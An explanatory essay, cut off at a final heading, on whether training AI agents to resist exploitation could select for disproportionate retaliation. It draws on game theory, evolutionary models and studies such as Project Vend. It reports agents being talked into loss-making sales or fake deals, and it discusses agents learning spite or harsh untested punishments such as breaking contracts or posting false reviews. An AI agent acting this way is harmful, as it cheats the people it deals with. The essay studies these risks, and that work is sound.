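# When training AI to resist exploitation produces disproportionate retaliation

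## Exploitation, retaliation and proportion

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying goods, negotiating a price or running a shop, without anyone checking each step. Agents deal with people, and increasingly with other agents, whose interests differ from those of the person they act for, and some of these parties cheat. Exploitation here means gaining by not cooperating with a party that cooperates with you, leaving it worse off. Retaliation means making a party worse off because of what it did to you, usually at some loss to yourself. Retaliation can protect against exploitation, because a party known to retaliate is a less attractive target, but it can also go much further than protection requires. It is an open question whether pressure on AI agents to resist exploitation would reliably push them that far.

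Developers have an obvious reason to train models to resist exploitation. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's language model, Claude, ran a small shop in the San Francisco office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Newer models, better tools and a fixed procedure for new orders mostly ended the loss-making weeks, but the agent remained so eager to please that staff could still trick it when they tried. Anthropic suspects the cause was its training for helpfulness, and says the models did business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Wall Street Journal reporters ran the same test and persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

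Those were 2025 models, and although models have improved a great deal since, many still have the same weakness. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping runs, and only Claude Opus never did. The choice of model mattered just as much in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where sellers tried six kinds of manipulation on buying agents. The strongest models resisted, while GPT-4o and some smaller models sent money to the manipulators.

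Owners may not notice when their agent does badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings for 69 employees. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger of two models was the seller and $38 when the weaker one was, but across the market people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Losing a haggle is milder than being cheated, but the result suggests that the agent has to protect its owner's interests because the owner will not. Customers will want this protection too, since, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching course *Cooperative Agents* points out, most people and companies would choose an assistant that protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark that already exposes agents to adversarial suppliers, scoring them on how well they run a simulated vending business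 for a year.

### People exploit cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that people exploit cooperative machines. Nearly 2,000 people each played one of five short economic games for money against either an anonymous human or an AI, and they knew which. The AI copied the choices of human players, so it cooperated about as often as a person in the same role.

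The effect is clearest in the Trust game. The first player can stop at once, which leaves both players with 30 points, or cooperate and let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each, or 100 for herself and none for her partner. She knows her partner has trusted her, so taking the 100 is clearly exploitation.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
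|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |

People exploited the AI when doing so earned them more, and neither mistrust nor a wish to beat the machine explains the gap between how they treated human and AI partners. Among second players in the Trust game, 79% had expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% had expected it of the AI. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator ends up ahead of her partner but earns less than she would have by cooperating, and there the difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant. In the Reciprocity game, which the team designed so that the partner's move was a pure kindness, those who exploited an AI also reported much less guilt than those who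 exploited a person.

The finding has limits. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. In the Trust game, 56% of second players cooperated with the AI and 66% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were nearly equal. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. In an experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that players reciprocated considerably more when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings. A shopping agent also has a human who benefits, so the American figures may overstate how much exploitation it would face, at least when the other side keeps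 that human in mind.

More importantly for this question, all these games ended after one encounter, so nobody could retaliate. They show that the temptation exists, but not what would remove it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers one hint. Its 1,152 participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and an exchange of messages each round. People cooperated less with agents that always kept their promises than with other people. They cooperated as much with "fair" agents as with humans, although these agents sometimes broke a promise. The fair agents weighed the joint interest against their own and leaned slightly towards their own. Because partners changed every round, the agents could not retaliate against a particular cheat, so the threat of personal retaliation was not what won people over.

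*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules oblige AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting those systems may become normal. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), Karpus raised a consequence of such exploitation: if drivers will not let a polite self-driving car join from a side road, should the car be more aggressive in order to be useful?

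In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) worry that training AI systems in competitive settings could select for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders, as evolution plausibly did in people. Selection here includes both gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters towards a training objective, and developers' and users' choices about which models to keep. Rewarding an agent for doing better than others could select for these traits, because another's loss would then count as its gain. Hammond and colleagues list the effect of such rewards among the questions that remain largely unanswered.

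### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory uses one game. Researchers have tested whether programs can cooperate in it since the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of 1980, as *CoopEval* (2026) recounts. In its simplest form, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the giver c and gives the other player b. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Throughout, b = 3 and c = 1, so a player's payoff in one round is:

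| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more in a round than cooperating would, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 0 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating. If they play repeatedly, each can base their choice on what happened in earlier rounds, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

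Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, except that after the other player defects, it still cooperates with a fixed probability q, called its forgiveness. Plain tit-for-tat has q = 0. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

These strategies look identical when neither player makes mistakes, since all of them cooperate in every round. They differ after an execution error, an accidental defection by a player who meant to cooperate. Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat and Ann slips once. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. The round after that, Ann defects and Bob cooperates, and they keep alternating without end. Each gets 3 and −1 in turn, averaging 1 a round instead of the 2 they had before. Under grim trigger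 the same slip is worse, because after two rounds at most both players defect for good and earn nothing. Under generous tit-for-tat the retaliation eventually stops. The slip sets off (1 − q)/q retaliatory defections on average, or two if q is one third.

### Two yardsticks of proportion

Calling a piece of retaliation disproportionate only makes sense against some yardstick, and two are in common use.

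One yardstick is the harm done. When Ann defects on Bob, he ends the round with −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. Matching retaliation makes the offender lose as much as the victim did, here 3. The other yardstick is deterrence. Ann gained only 1 by defecting, because she avoided the cost of cooperating. The least deterrent retaliation is the smallest expected loss that makes the offence unprofitable. If retaliation is certain and immediate, any loss above 1 is enough.

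Measuring proportion by harm and measuring it by deterrence give different answers even in the simplest case. Tit-for-tat answers one defection with one defection, which takes 3 from the offender. That is exactly proportionate to the harm, but about three times what is needed to deter.

Retaliation can also go well beyond the harm and still only just deter. Suppose the victim can trace the offender only one time in five. To make the offender's expected loss more than 1, the victim must impose a loss of more than 5 each time he retaliates, so a loss of 5.5 is barely enough. Delay and error change these figures, as the fuller calculation for repeated games shows. Much of the argument over whether feuding people or trained agents overreact depends on whether the speaker is comparing the retaliation with the harm or with what deterrence requires, and speakers often don't say which.

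Proportion concerns the size of a response, which is separate from its purpose. Someone who punishes to deter has no reason to punish when doing so would prevent no further offences. A vengeful person wants to harm a wrongdoer for its own sake. The clearest test is a last encounter that nobody else will hear of, where only the vengeful person would still punish. In ordinary life the two motives are hard to tell apart, since a vengeful person also deters others. Hammond and colleagues grant that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish defectors, but they call vengefulness "a crude instrument" and expect carefully calibrated punishment to work better. The distinction is also a reason not to infer a player's motives from its moves. The Cooperative AI Foundation course offers "vengeful and wholly unforgiving" as a label for the Grudger, a character in an online game that plays grim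 trigger. "Unforgiving" is accurate, but "vengeful" implies a motive, and a player might adopt the grim trigger rule out of cold calculation.

Retaliation can also be excessive in four ways that a single score would not distinguish. Severity is the loss that one act imposes, frequency is the share of offences that draw a response, and duration is how long the response lasts. The fourth is the target, who may be the offender, the offender's brother or a stranger who looks similar. Grim trigger is no more severe than tit-for-tat in any one round, since both withhold the same benefit of 3, and is excessive only in duration. The basic game cannot represent severity, because the worst a player can do is stop giving. An agent in a real market could also break a contract or post a false review. An agent that looks restrained in the prisoner's dilemma has therefore been tested only on frequency and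 duration.

### Herders and market agents

The best-known claim that exposure to exploitation makes people retaliate excessively is the culture-of-honor hypothesis, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen made prominent in the 1990s. It starts from the fact that a herd, unlike a field, can be stolen in one night, and with it a family's living. Herders have also tended to live far apart, in places where no sheriff or court would get the animals back.

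In that position, an owner's best protection is his reputation. If everyone believes that he will answer a small theft, or even an insult, with violence, thieves will go elsewhere. People will only keep believing this if he does respond violently, so he cannot let small offenses pass. On this account, the habit develops over time into a culture of honor, a set of norms under which a man must answer insults and thefts with force to keep his reputation. The norms may persist after the herds are gone. The hypothesis therefore predicts harsh retaliation where property is easy to steal and no authority protects it.

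An AI agent in an open market faces some of the same conditions. Money and digital goods move faster than cattle, and the agent deals with strangers, some of whom will test what it tolerates. Legal protection is also weak. Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", and Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports a group of banks cautioning that shopping by AI agents may outpace consumer protections. Ways to identify agents and track their reputations are emerging too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists a protocol, ERC-8004, meant to establish whether an agent is who it claims to be and whether it has behaved well.

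The differences are at least as large. A rustler can be recognized and usually has a family, but an online cheat can come back under a new name. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested language-model agents in simulated markets where only reputation protected traders, and detected an intent to re-enter under a new identity at a rate of about 63%. When offenders can disappear this way, retaliation seldom reaches them, so by the arithmetic above it would have to be very severe to deter at all. It would also hit more of the wrong parties. A herder's reputation is also his own, whereas many agents may run on a handful of underlying models, so one agent's harshness could protect thousands of others, and one known weakness could expose them all.

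An agent also has more ways to defend itself without retaliating than a herder far from any court. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent faced theft when an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. The agent proposed messaging the thieves to demand the money, although it didn't know who they were, and then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. Neither idea helped, but Anthropic had given the agent a simpler defence against customers who might not pay for an order. It could create payment links and collect the money before ordering the goods.

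## How much retaliation repeated games require

An agent can't always collect the money first. If it deals repeatedly with the same party, it can also defend itself by withholding cooperation after being cheated. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs determine how often it has to do so.

### The least retaliation that deters

Suppose Bob plays generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness q, and Ann considers defecting once. She saves c, the cost of cooperating. In the next round Bob defects with probability 1 − q, and if he does, she misses the benefit b. Her expected loss is therefore (1 − q)b, and defecting doesn't pay as long as

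(1 − q)b ≥ c, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, Bob needs to retaliate against only slightly more than one in three of Ann's defections, since at exactly one in three she breaks even. Her expected loss from retaliation is then just over 1 per defection, about a third of the harm she did him.

A cleverer pattern of defections would not help Ann, because Bob reacts only to her last move. Each defection raises her payoff by 1 in that round and lowers her expected payoff by (1 − q)b in the next, whatever she does before and after it.

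A longer memory spreads the retaliation over more rounds without changing its total. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies players who count how many times the other side defected in the last n rounds. For each defection they remember, they must lower their chance of cooperating by c/(nb). If Bob remembers three rounds, that is one ninth per defection. He remembers Ann's defection for three rounds, and in each she has a one-in-nine chance of losing 3, so her expected loss is again 1 in total.

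The required rate of retaliation depends on how valuable the relationship is. If b were only 1.5, Bob would have to retaliate against two defections in three, because Ann would lose less from each interruption.

Bob also has to retaliate more often if he delays. Suppose that after every round there is a 10% chance that he and Ann never meet again. Retaliation in the next round reaches Ann only 90% of the time, so Bob has to answer 37% of her defections instead of 33%. If he retaliates five rounds after the offence, he has to answer 56%, and after ten rounds 96%. With any longer delay, a single defection in return is not enough even if Bob answers every offence.

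Errors have a similar effect. If one move in twenty is the opposite of what the player intended, the required rate is again 37%. Bob then sometimes defects after Ann cooperates and sometimes cooperates when he meant to retaliate, so her conduct makes less difference to how he treats her.

### Offences that are hard to trace

So far Bob has known who cheated him. If he can identify the cheater only one time in four, the penalty must be at least 4 to deter cheating, which is more than the harm of 3. The smallest retaliation that deters cheating exceeds the harm whenever his chance of identifying the cheater is below c/b, which is one in three here.

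Bob can withhold at most 3 from anyone in a single round, so to take an average of 4 for each traced offence, he would have to defect for one round and then, one time in three, for a second. Outside the game, he could reach the same total by doing something more severe.

Deterring theft takes a harsher penalty relative to the harm. A defection in this game harms the victim three times as much as it benefits the offender, but a stolen animal mostly just changes hands, so the thief gains about as much as the owner loses. If both amounts are 3 and the owner catches one thief in four, the penalty has to be 12, four times the harm. An observer who compared the theft with the response would call that excessive, but a smaller penalty would leave stealing profitable. Whether real feuds come near this ratio depends on how often victims identify the thief, which nobody can infer from the harshness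 of the response alone. The calculation also leaves out onlookers. If word of a retaliation deters them too, each retaliation gives the victim more protection.

Better tracing proportionally reduces the penalty needed for deterrence, so catching one offender in two instead of one in four halves it. Now suppose that a party that cooperated is wrongly blamed one time in twenty. Deterrence then depends on the difference between an offender's risk of blame and a cooperator's, which is one in four minus one in twenty, or one in five. The penalty needed rises to 5, and parties that cooperated lose a quarter of a point on average each time. If Bob's guesses are no better than chance, no penalty will deter offenders.

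Misdirected retaliation can also spread. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models players who sometimes respond to one partner as if he were another. With b = 3 and c = 1, it places one player who always defects in the middle of a five-by-five grid and conditional cooperators in the other 24 positions. When the cooperators play tit-for-tat, defection passes from neighbor to neighbor until cooperation dies out. When they forgive one defection in three, only the players next to the defector lose much.

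The more often confusion misdirected responses, the less forgiving the cooperators could be before a lone defector out-earned them. In a group of 16 who all dealt with one another, players who forgave one defection in three out-earned the defector only while the rate of confusion was below about 41%.

### What excess costs when players slip

A strategy of excessive retaliation does no harm while everybody cooperates, because nothing triggers it, but it can do harm once players make mistakes. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculated how often two identical players cooperate when they make rare errors. In their model, a player who means to defect may also cooperate by mistake.

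Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make errors cooperate only half the time in the long run. The first error moves them from mutual cooperation to alternating defections. The next is equally likely to restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, and from mutual defection another error starts the alternation again. Over time, they spend a quarter of the game in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. Making errors rarer does not change these long-run proportions, because the errors that restore cooperation become rarer too. Two grim players hardly ever cooperate.

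The table gives long-run figures for b = 3 and c = 1 when one move in a hundred goes wrong. At that error rate, forgiveness of up to 0.66 still deters defection.

| Both players use | Share of moves that are cooperative | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.65 | 98% | 1.97 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 97% | 1.94 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 0.1 | 92% | 1.83 |
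| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 1.00 |
| Grim trigger | 1% | 0.02 |

A little forgiveness provides most of the benefit. Players who retaliate against two out of three defections do so about twice as often as they need to, but this lowers their payoff by only 0.03 per round. Players who never forgive lose half their payoff. Errors therefore create strong pressure against never forgiving, but very little against retaliating moderately more than necessary.

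Forgiving also has an advantage against other kinds of opponent. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) recounts a 1995 study in which Wu and Axelrod tested several strategies against the 63 entries from Axelrod's second tournament, with an error rate of 1%. Generous tit-for-tat performed strongly, as did contrite tit-for-tat, which does not retaliate when punished for its own mistakes.

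### Learners that lose forgiveness and regain it

Learners may not find a strategy even if it has a high payoff. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that learn from their own payoffs. Each agent has a reciprocity p, the probability that it cooperates after the other player cooperated, and a forgiveness q, the probability that it cooperates after the other player defected. Both start at random values.

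In each learning step, every agent plays all the others, works out which small change in p and q would most increase its own average payoff, and makes that change. This is gradient ascent, the same kind of method developers use to train neural networks, but it adjusts only two numbers here. The agents are short-sighted and don't account for the others learning too. An agent's learning rate determines how much its p and q change in a step. The rate is 0.2 for all agents in one version and varies between 0.01 and 0.39 in the other. The payoffs are b = 1 and c = 1/2, so c/b is 1/2.

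What an agent learns depends on how strongly its partners respond to it. One more act of cooperation raises a partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by that partner's p − q. The agent gives up c and gains b(p − q) on average, so cooperating more raises its payoff only against partners whose p − q exceeds c/b. For a partner who always returns cooperation, p is 1, and this becomes the condition for deterrence derived above.

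The values start out random, so on average partners are no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Every agent therefore gains by cooperating less in all circumstances, and both p and q fall. In every simulated population, forgiveness falls to 0.001, the minimum the model allows. This happens because agents are learning to exploit partners who retaliate too little, not because they are learning to punish. Any cooperation with such partners is wasted, including forgiveness.

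After the collapse, the outcome depends on how much reciprocity is left. With uniform learning rates, the agents have lost too much of it, and the whole population ends up always defecting. With varied rates, the slow learners keep their original values while the fast ones quickly shift toward defection, so nearly everyone around the slow learners is defecting by the time they start to change. An agent surrounded by defectors rarely responds to cooperation, so its reciprocity has almost no effect on its score and barely changes, while its forgiveness drops quickly. In a population of only defectors, forgiveness would drop 999 times as fast as reciprocity changes.

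Some slow learners therefore still reciprocate when their forgiveness is at its lowest, which makes them close to tit-for-tat players. Their presence makes cooperation advantageous for others, and reciprocity spreads. Once partners respond strongly enough, forgiving becomes advantageous too, and forgiveness rises to about one half, which is 1 − c/b. Near that level, a few agents begin to exploit the others, who become slightly less forgiving, and the exploitation declines.

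In the favorable case, then, selfish learning eventually leads to the minimum retaliation needed for deterrence, but only after a long unforgiving phase. In the varied population, the agents' forgiveness was still minimal at step 4,500. By step 5,800 they had all become fully reciprocal, with forgiveness averaging 0.41. Stopping training at step 4,500 would have produced unforgiving agents.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population at minimal forgiveness must end in permanent defection if its reciprocity is low enough. They also give a condition under which it must reach tit-for-tat, assuming forgiveness stays at its minimum throughout. Among populations with full reciprocity, they prove that generous tit-for-tat at the c/b threshold is the only resting point, and that if identical agents with one shared, moderate learning rate all become slightly too forgiving, they can never return to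 that point. They show the initial collapse of forgiveness and the later climb to generous tit-for-tat only in simulations.

Like varied learning rates, random noise in the learning steps promoted cooperation in a large population with uniform rates. The noise did not help agents that learned in isolated pairs. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation. Populations of ten gave mixed results. Training two agents only against each other is closer to the isolated pairs than to the population of 2,500. But neural networks can learn far richer strategies than two probabilities can describe, so experiments are needed to determine how they behave.

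### Partners and rivals

Each of these agents tries to raise its own payoff and does not count another agent's gain as a loss. Agents face much more pressure not to forgive when success means doing better than the other player.

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, found that most well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma are either partner or rival strategies. A player using a partner strategy aims for mutual cooperation and, if the other player refuses, ensures that she earns no more than she would have by cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner strategy as long as the probability of forgiving a defection is at most 1 − c/b, where c is what a player gives up by cooperating and b is what the other player gains. A player using a rival strategy never earns less than the opponent. The simplest rival strategy is to always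 defect. Extortionate strategies, which reward the other player for cooperating but secure the larger share of the gains for their user, are also rival strategies.

A rival, meaning a strategy that never averages less than its opponent, cannot forgive at all if it reacts only to the last move. Suppose Ann defects in every round against Bob, who forgives two defections in three. She gets 3 in each round he forgives and 0 in the others, an average of 2, which is what mutual cooperation would have given her. Bob has deterred her in the sense that she gains nothing by defecting, but he averages −2/3, far less than she does. If he had played tit-for-tat, both would have averaged 0.

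Whether Bob's lower score matters depends on how strategies spread. In evolutionary models, players tend to copy those who earn more than they do. In a population of two, your opponent is your only competitor, so taking a point from her helps you as much as earning one. In a large population, hurting one opponent doesn't affect your other competitors, and any payoff you give up to do it lowers your score relative to all of theirs. Hilbe and colleagues therefore say that small populations select for spite.

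Murase and colleagues derived a formula for comparing two strategies, which can be used to calculate how forgiving generous tit-for-tat can be and still be favored over always defecting. It is favored if a single generous player is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a generous population. Suppose a player who cooperates loses c = 1 and gives the other player b = 3, errors are rare, and all N players in the population play one another. The formula then shows that generous tit-for-tat is favored when q, its probability of cooperating after the other player defects, is less than 1/2 − 1/N.

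| Population size | Forgiveness must be below | Share of defections a player must answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | more than all of them |
| 4 | 0.25 | more than 75% |
| 10 | 0.40 | more than 60% |
| Very large | 0.50 | more than 50% |

Retaliating against one defection in three is enough for deterrence. In a population of four, a strategy has to retaliate more than twice as often as that to be favored over plain defection, and in a population of two even tit-for-tat only ties with it. The retaliation needed to be favored always exceeds the amount needed for deterrence, because a spreading strategy has to compete while defectors are still common, and a forgiving player scores less than each defector it meets. In this contest between only two strategies, competition on relative score therefore selects for more retaliation than deterrence needs.

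Simulations with more strategies give similar results. Murase and colleagues let 120 players choose among all 16 deterministic strategies that depend only on the last round, with b = 3. In a single large population, nearly everyone ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift, a cooperative strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and otherwise switches. They then split the same 120 players into 60 pairs, in which players copied their partner far more often than an outsider. Always defecting and grim trigger then became the most common strategies.

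Small groups don't always harm cooperation, however. When the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5, players in pairs cooperated more than those in the single population. Pairs that cooperated earned more than pairs that didn't, and outsiders copied them. Comparing players with their opponents breeds rivalry, but comparing them with players in other groups can have the opposite effect.

There is thus a mechanism by which rewarding agents for beating one another could select for spite, as Hammond and colleagues worry. However, much of what spreads under these conditions is not retaliation, since a player who always defects treats cooperators and cheats alike. Extortion does well there too. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortioners hold their ground in very small populations and do well when two separate populations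 adapt to each other. In the second case, the population that adapts more slowly benefits.

### CAPRI, a partner and a rival at once

A strategy that was both a partner and a rival would combine full cooperation among its own kind with complete protection against being outscored. The difficulty lies in errors: such a player has to forgive a mistaken defection and punish a deliberate one without knowing which it was. No deterministic strategy that remembers a single round manages this. By an exhaustive computer search, Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, found strategies with longer memories that do, and they called them friendly rivals. The one they singled out, CAPRI, remembers three rounds and takes its name from its rules:

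1. Cooperate as long as both players have been cooperating.
2. Accept punishment: after defecting by mistake, keep cooperating while the other player retaliates.
3. Punish a defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then return to cooperation.
4. Recover: when either player cooperates after a spell of mutual defection, cooperate again.
5. In all other cases, defect.

Suppose Ann and Bob both play CAPRI and Ann slips once, with b = 3 and c = 1.

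| Round | Ann | Bob | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | cooperates (rule 2) | defects (rule 3) | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |

Two tit-for-tat players would keep alternating defections after round 2. Here Ann treats Bob's defection as a response to her own mistake and doesn't retaliate. Each has earned 2 instead of 4 over the first two rounds, and neither is ahead. No friendly rival can retaliate less or recover faster, because Bob has to defect at least once to avoid falling behind. His response matches the harm exactly, so it is still three times what deterrence requires.

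Friendly rivals are rare. Only eight of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds qualify. Of the 18 billion billion that remember three rounds, about 7 trillion qualify, or roughly one in 2.6 million.

CAPRI is also gentle in only a few situations. Its first four rules cover little more than mutual cooperation, a single slip from it and the way out of mutual defection. In every other case, the fifth rule is to defect. Suppose Ann, who no longer plays CAPRI, defects twice in a row and cooperates in every round after that. By Murase and Baek's published action table, Bob answers the first defection under rule 3. The second fits none of the rules for cooperating, so he defects, and he keeps defecting for as long as she cooperates, unless an accident intervenes. To get him to cooperate again, she would have to defect alongside him for two rounds and then return to cooperating.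 By the harm yardstick, Bob answers two defections with an unlimited number of his own.

An ordinary reciprocator does little better. If Ann plays tit-for-tat and slips once, she cooperates in round 2 but defects in round 3 in response to Bob's punishment. Bob treats this as a new offence, which none of his lenient rules covers, and both players defect from round 5 on. If Ann had known to accept the punishment, Bob would have retaliated for only one round. Murase and Baek place CAPRI closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat.

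The fifth rule makes defection the default because an opponent can repeatedly try to recreate any situation in which a player cooperates unconditionally. Defecting by default removes all such situations, which makes it safe against every possible exploiter but also harsh towards anyone who makes an unusual mistake or follows different conventions. CAPRI therefore works best when the other player knows its rules, and Murase and Baek recommend announcing them.

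The strategy becomes more demanding with more players. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) extends it to groups who contribute to a common pool. Players in a group of n have to remember 2n − 1 rounds, and one player's mistake draws a simultaneous defection from every other member before cooperation resumes.

It is less clear whether evolution or training would find such a strategy. CAPRI dominated most simulated populations when researchers repeatedly introduced it alongside simpler strategies. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) instead drew new strategies at random from all those with up to three rounds of memory. In a single well-mixed population, friendly rivals made up only about one player in a thousand, because being just a partner or just a rival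 was usually good enough. They became dominant only when the population was divided into groups, where players had to do well both against their neighbors and compared with outsiders.

### Threats that nobody tests

Harsh rules can also survive training for a reason that doesn't depend on rivalry. Macé and colleagues argue that if an agent never carries out a threat during training, nothing in training selects against that threat. Suppose several agents always cooperate with one another and never make mistakes. One would forgive two out of three defections, another would retaliate once, and a third would retaliate for a thousand rounds. They all earn 2 in every round, so training based only on scores gives no advantage to any of them. The severity of the unused response then depends on chance or on the agents' dispositions before training.

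Hilbe and colleagues describe the same problem in evolutionary terms. If players never make mistakes, strategies that behave identically can always replace one another by random drift. In a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, unconditional cooperators do just as well and may spread by luck. Defectors can then invade and exploit them.

Drift alone could make agents too lenient as easily as too harsh, but exploiters correct only excessive leniency, because the more readily an agent forgives a defector, the more it loses. Training that exposes agents to cheats but never to honest mistakes therefore limits how lenient they become but not how harsh.

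Errors test how harshly a player retaliates, provided that they are frequent enough to affect its score. Consider two grim players in games of a hundred rounds. If one move in ten thousand goes wrong, a slip occurs in about 2% of games, and their average score falls by about 1%. A penalty that small could easily have no noticeable effect on training. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, 87% of games contain a slip, and the players lose more than half of their score. More errors are not always better, though, since high error rates favored rivals over partners in Murase and Baek's simulations.

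The errors also have to trigger the response being tested. Single slips reveal almost nothing about what an agent would do after two defections in a row, which is why two CAPRI players can keep their fifth rule while losing almost no payoff. The slow learners in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations kept their reciprocity for the same reason, since they almost never had occasion to use it among defectors. An agent that can do more than stop cooperating, such as by breaking a contract or posting a false review, may never have done so in training. If so, its scores don't show how severely it would retaliate.

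## Evolutionary models of a reputation for fighting back

So far, Bob's retaliation has influenced only Ann. It can also deter other people who hear about it from attacking him, so a fight may benefit Bob overall even if he loses more in it than he recovers.

Suppose a thief takes a sheep worth 3. The owner would lose another 5 by going after him, counting the risk of injury, and would not get the sheep back. If nobody else will know, fighting only makes the owner worse off. But suppose ten neighbors hear about the fight, and each would otherwise have had a one-in-five chance of robbing him. The fight then prevents two thefts on average and saves him 6. With twenty such neighbors, he could lose up to 12 by fighting, four times what the sheep was worth, and still break even.

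How much an owner can lose by retaliating and still come out ahead depends on his audience and has no fixed relation to the offense, so a trivial theft could justify as much retaliation as a serious one. This is the main theoretical argument for expecting people under threat of exploitation to retaliate out of proportion to the harm. The argument doesn't establish how much retaliation the owner needs, since he only has to convince the neighbors.

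Many models of punishment left out the benefit of being known as a punisher. *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2011) recounts that studies had concluded that punishing strategies usually do worse than some strategies that don't punish. It suggests that the threat that comes with a punisher's reputation may explain how punishment evolved.

### Fights with an audience

Biologists study contests with the hawk-dove game, in which two animals want the same thing. A hawk fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk, and two doves settle the matter without a fight. If the prize is worth 3 and losing a fight costs 4, the average payoffs are:

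| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| You play hawk | (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 | 3 |
| You play dove | 0 | 1.5 |

Hawks do well when they are rare but worse as they become more common. The population settles where hawks and doves do equally well, which here means three hawks for every dove. At that ratio, 56% of contests are between two hawks.

In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone added eavesdroppers, animals that watch the contests of others. An eavesdropper plays dove against an animal that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost. Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, restate the model and give formulas for the mix of strategies it leads to. With the payoffs above, they yield:

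| | Nobody eavesdrops | Some eavesdrop |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 75% | 75% |
| Doves | 25% | 4% |
| Eavesdroppers | none | 21% |
| Contests that turn into fights | 56% | 72% |
| Average payoff per contest | 0.375 | 0.06 |

Eavesdropping lets animals avoid proven fighters, but it still leads to more fights, because an audience makes winning more valuable and so more animals fight for it. When defeat is severe, with a payoff of −4 against 1 for winning, fights occur in 6% of contests without eavesdroppers and 17% with them. The increase would be larger if eavesdroppers didn't avoid proven fighters, since animals with an audience play hawk half the time and chance alone would produce fights in 25% of contests. In the first example, a hawk that has just won takes the whole prize from the next eavesdropper it meets, while a hawk that has just lost has to fight and on average loses 0.5.

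Baker and colleagues found an exception when relatives in their model met more often than they would by chance. Eavesdropping could then reduce fighting, but only if fights did little harm, relatedness was moderate and eavesdroppers misjudged the last contest almost half the time. Among close relatives, doves took over the population, so there were no fights.

In the model, an audience can make animals more aggressive in general, which may leave them all worse off. This aggression isn't retaliation, because there is no offence to retaliate against.

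### Honor, aggression and the police

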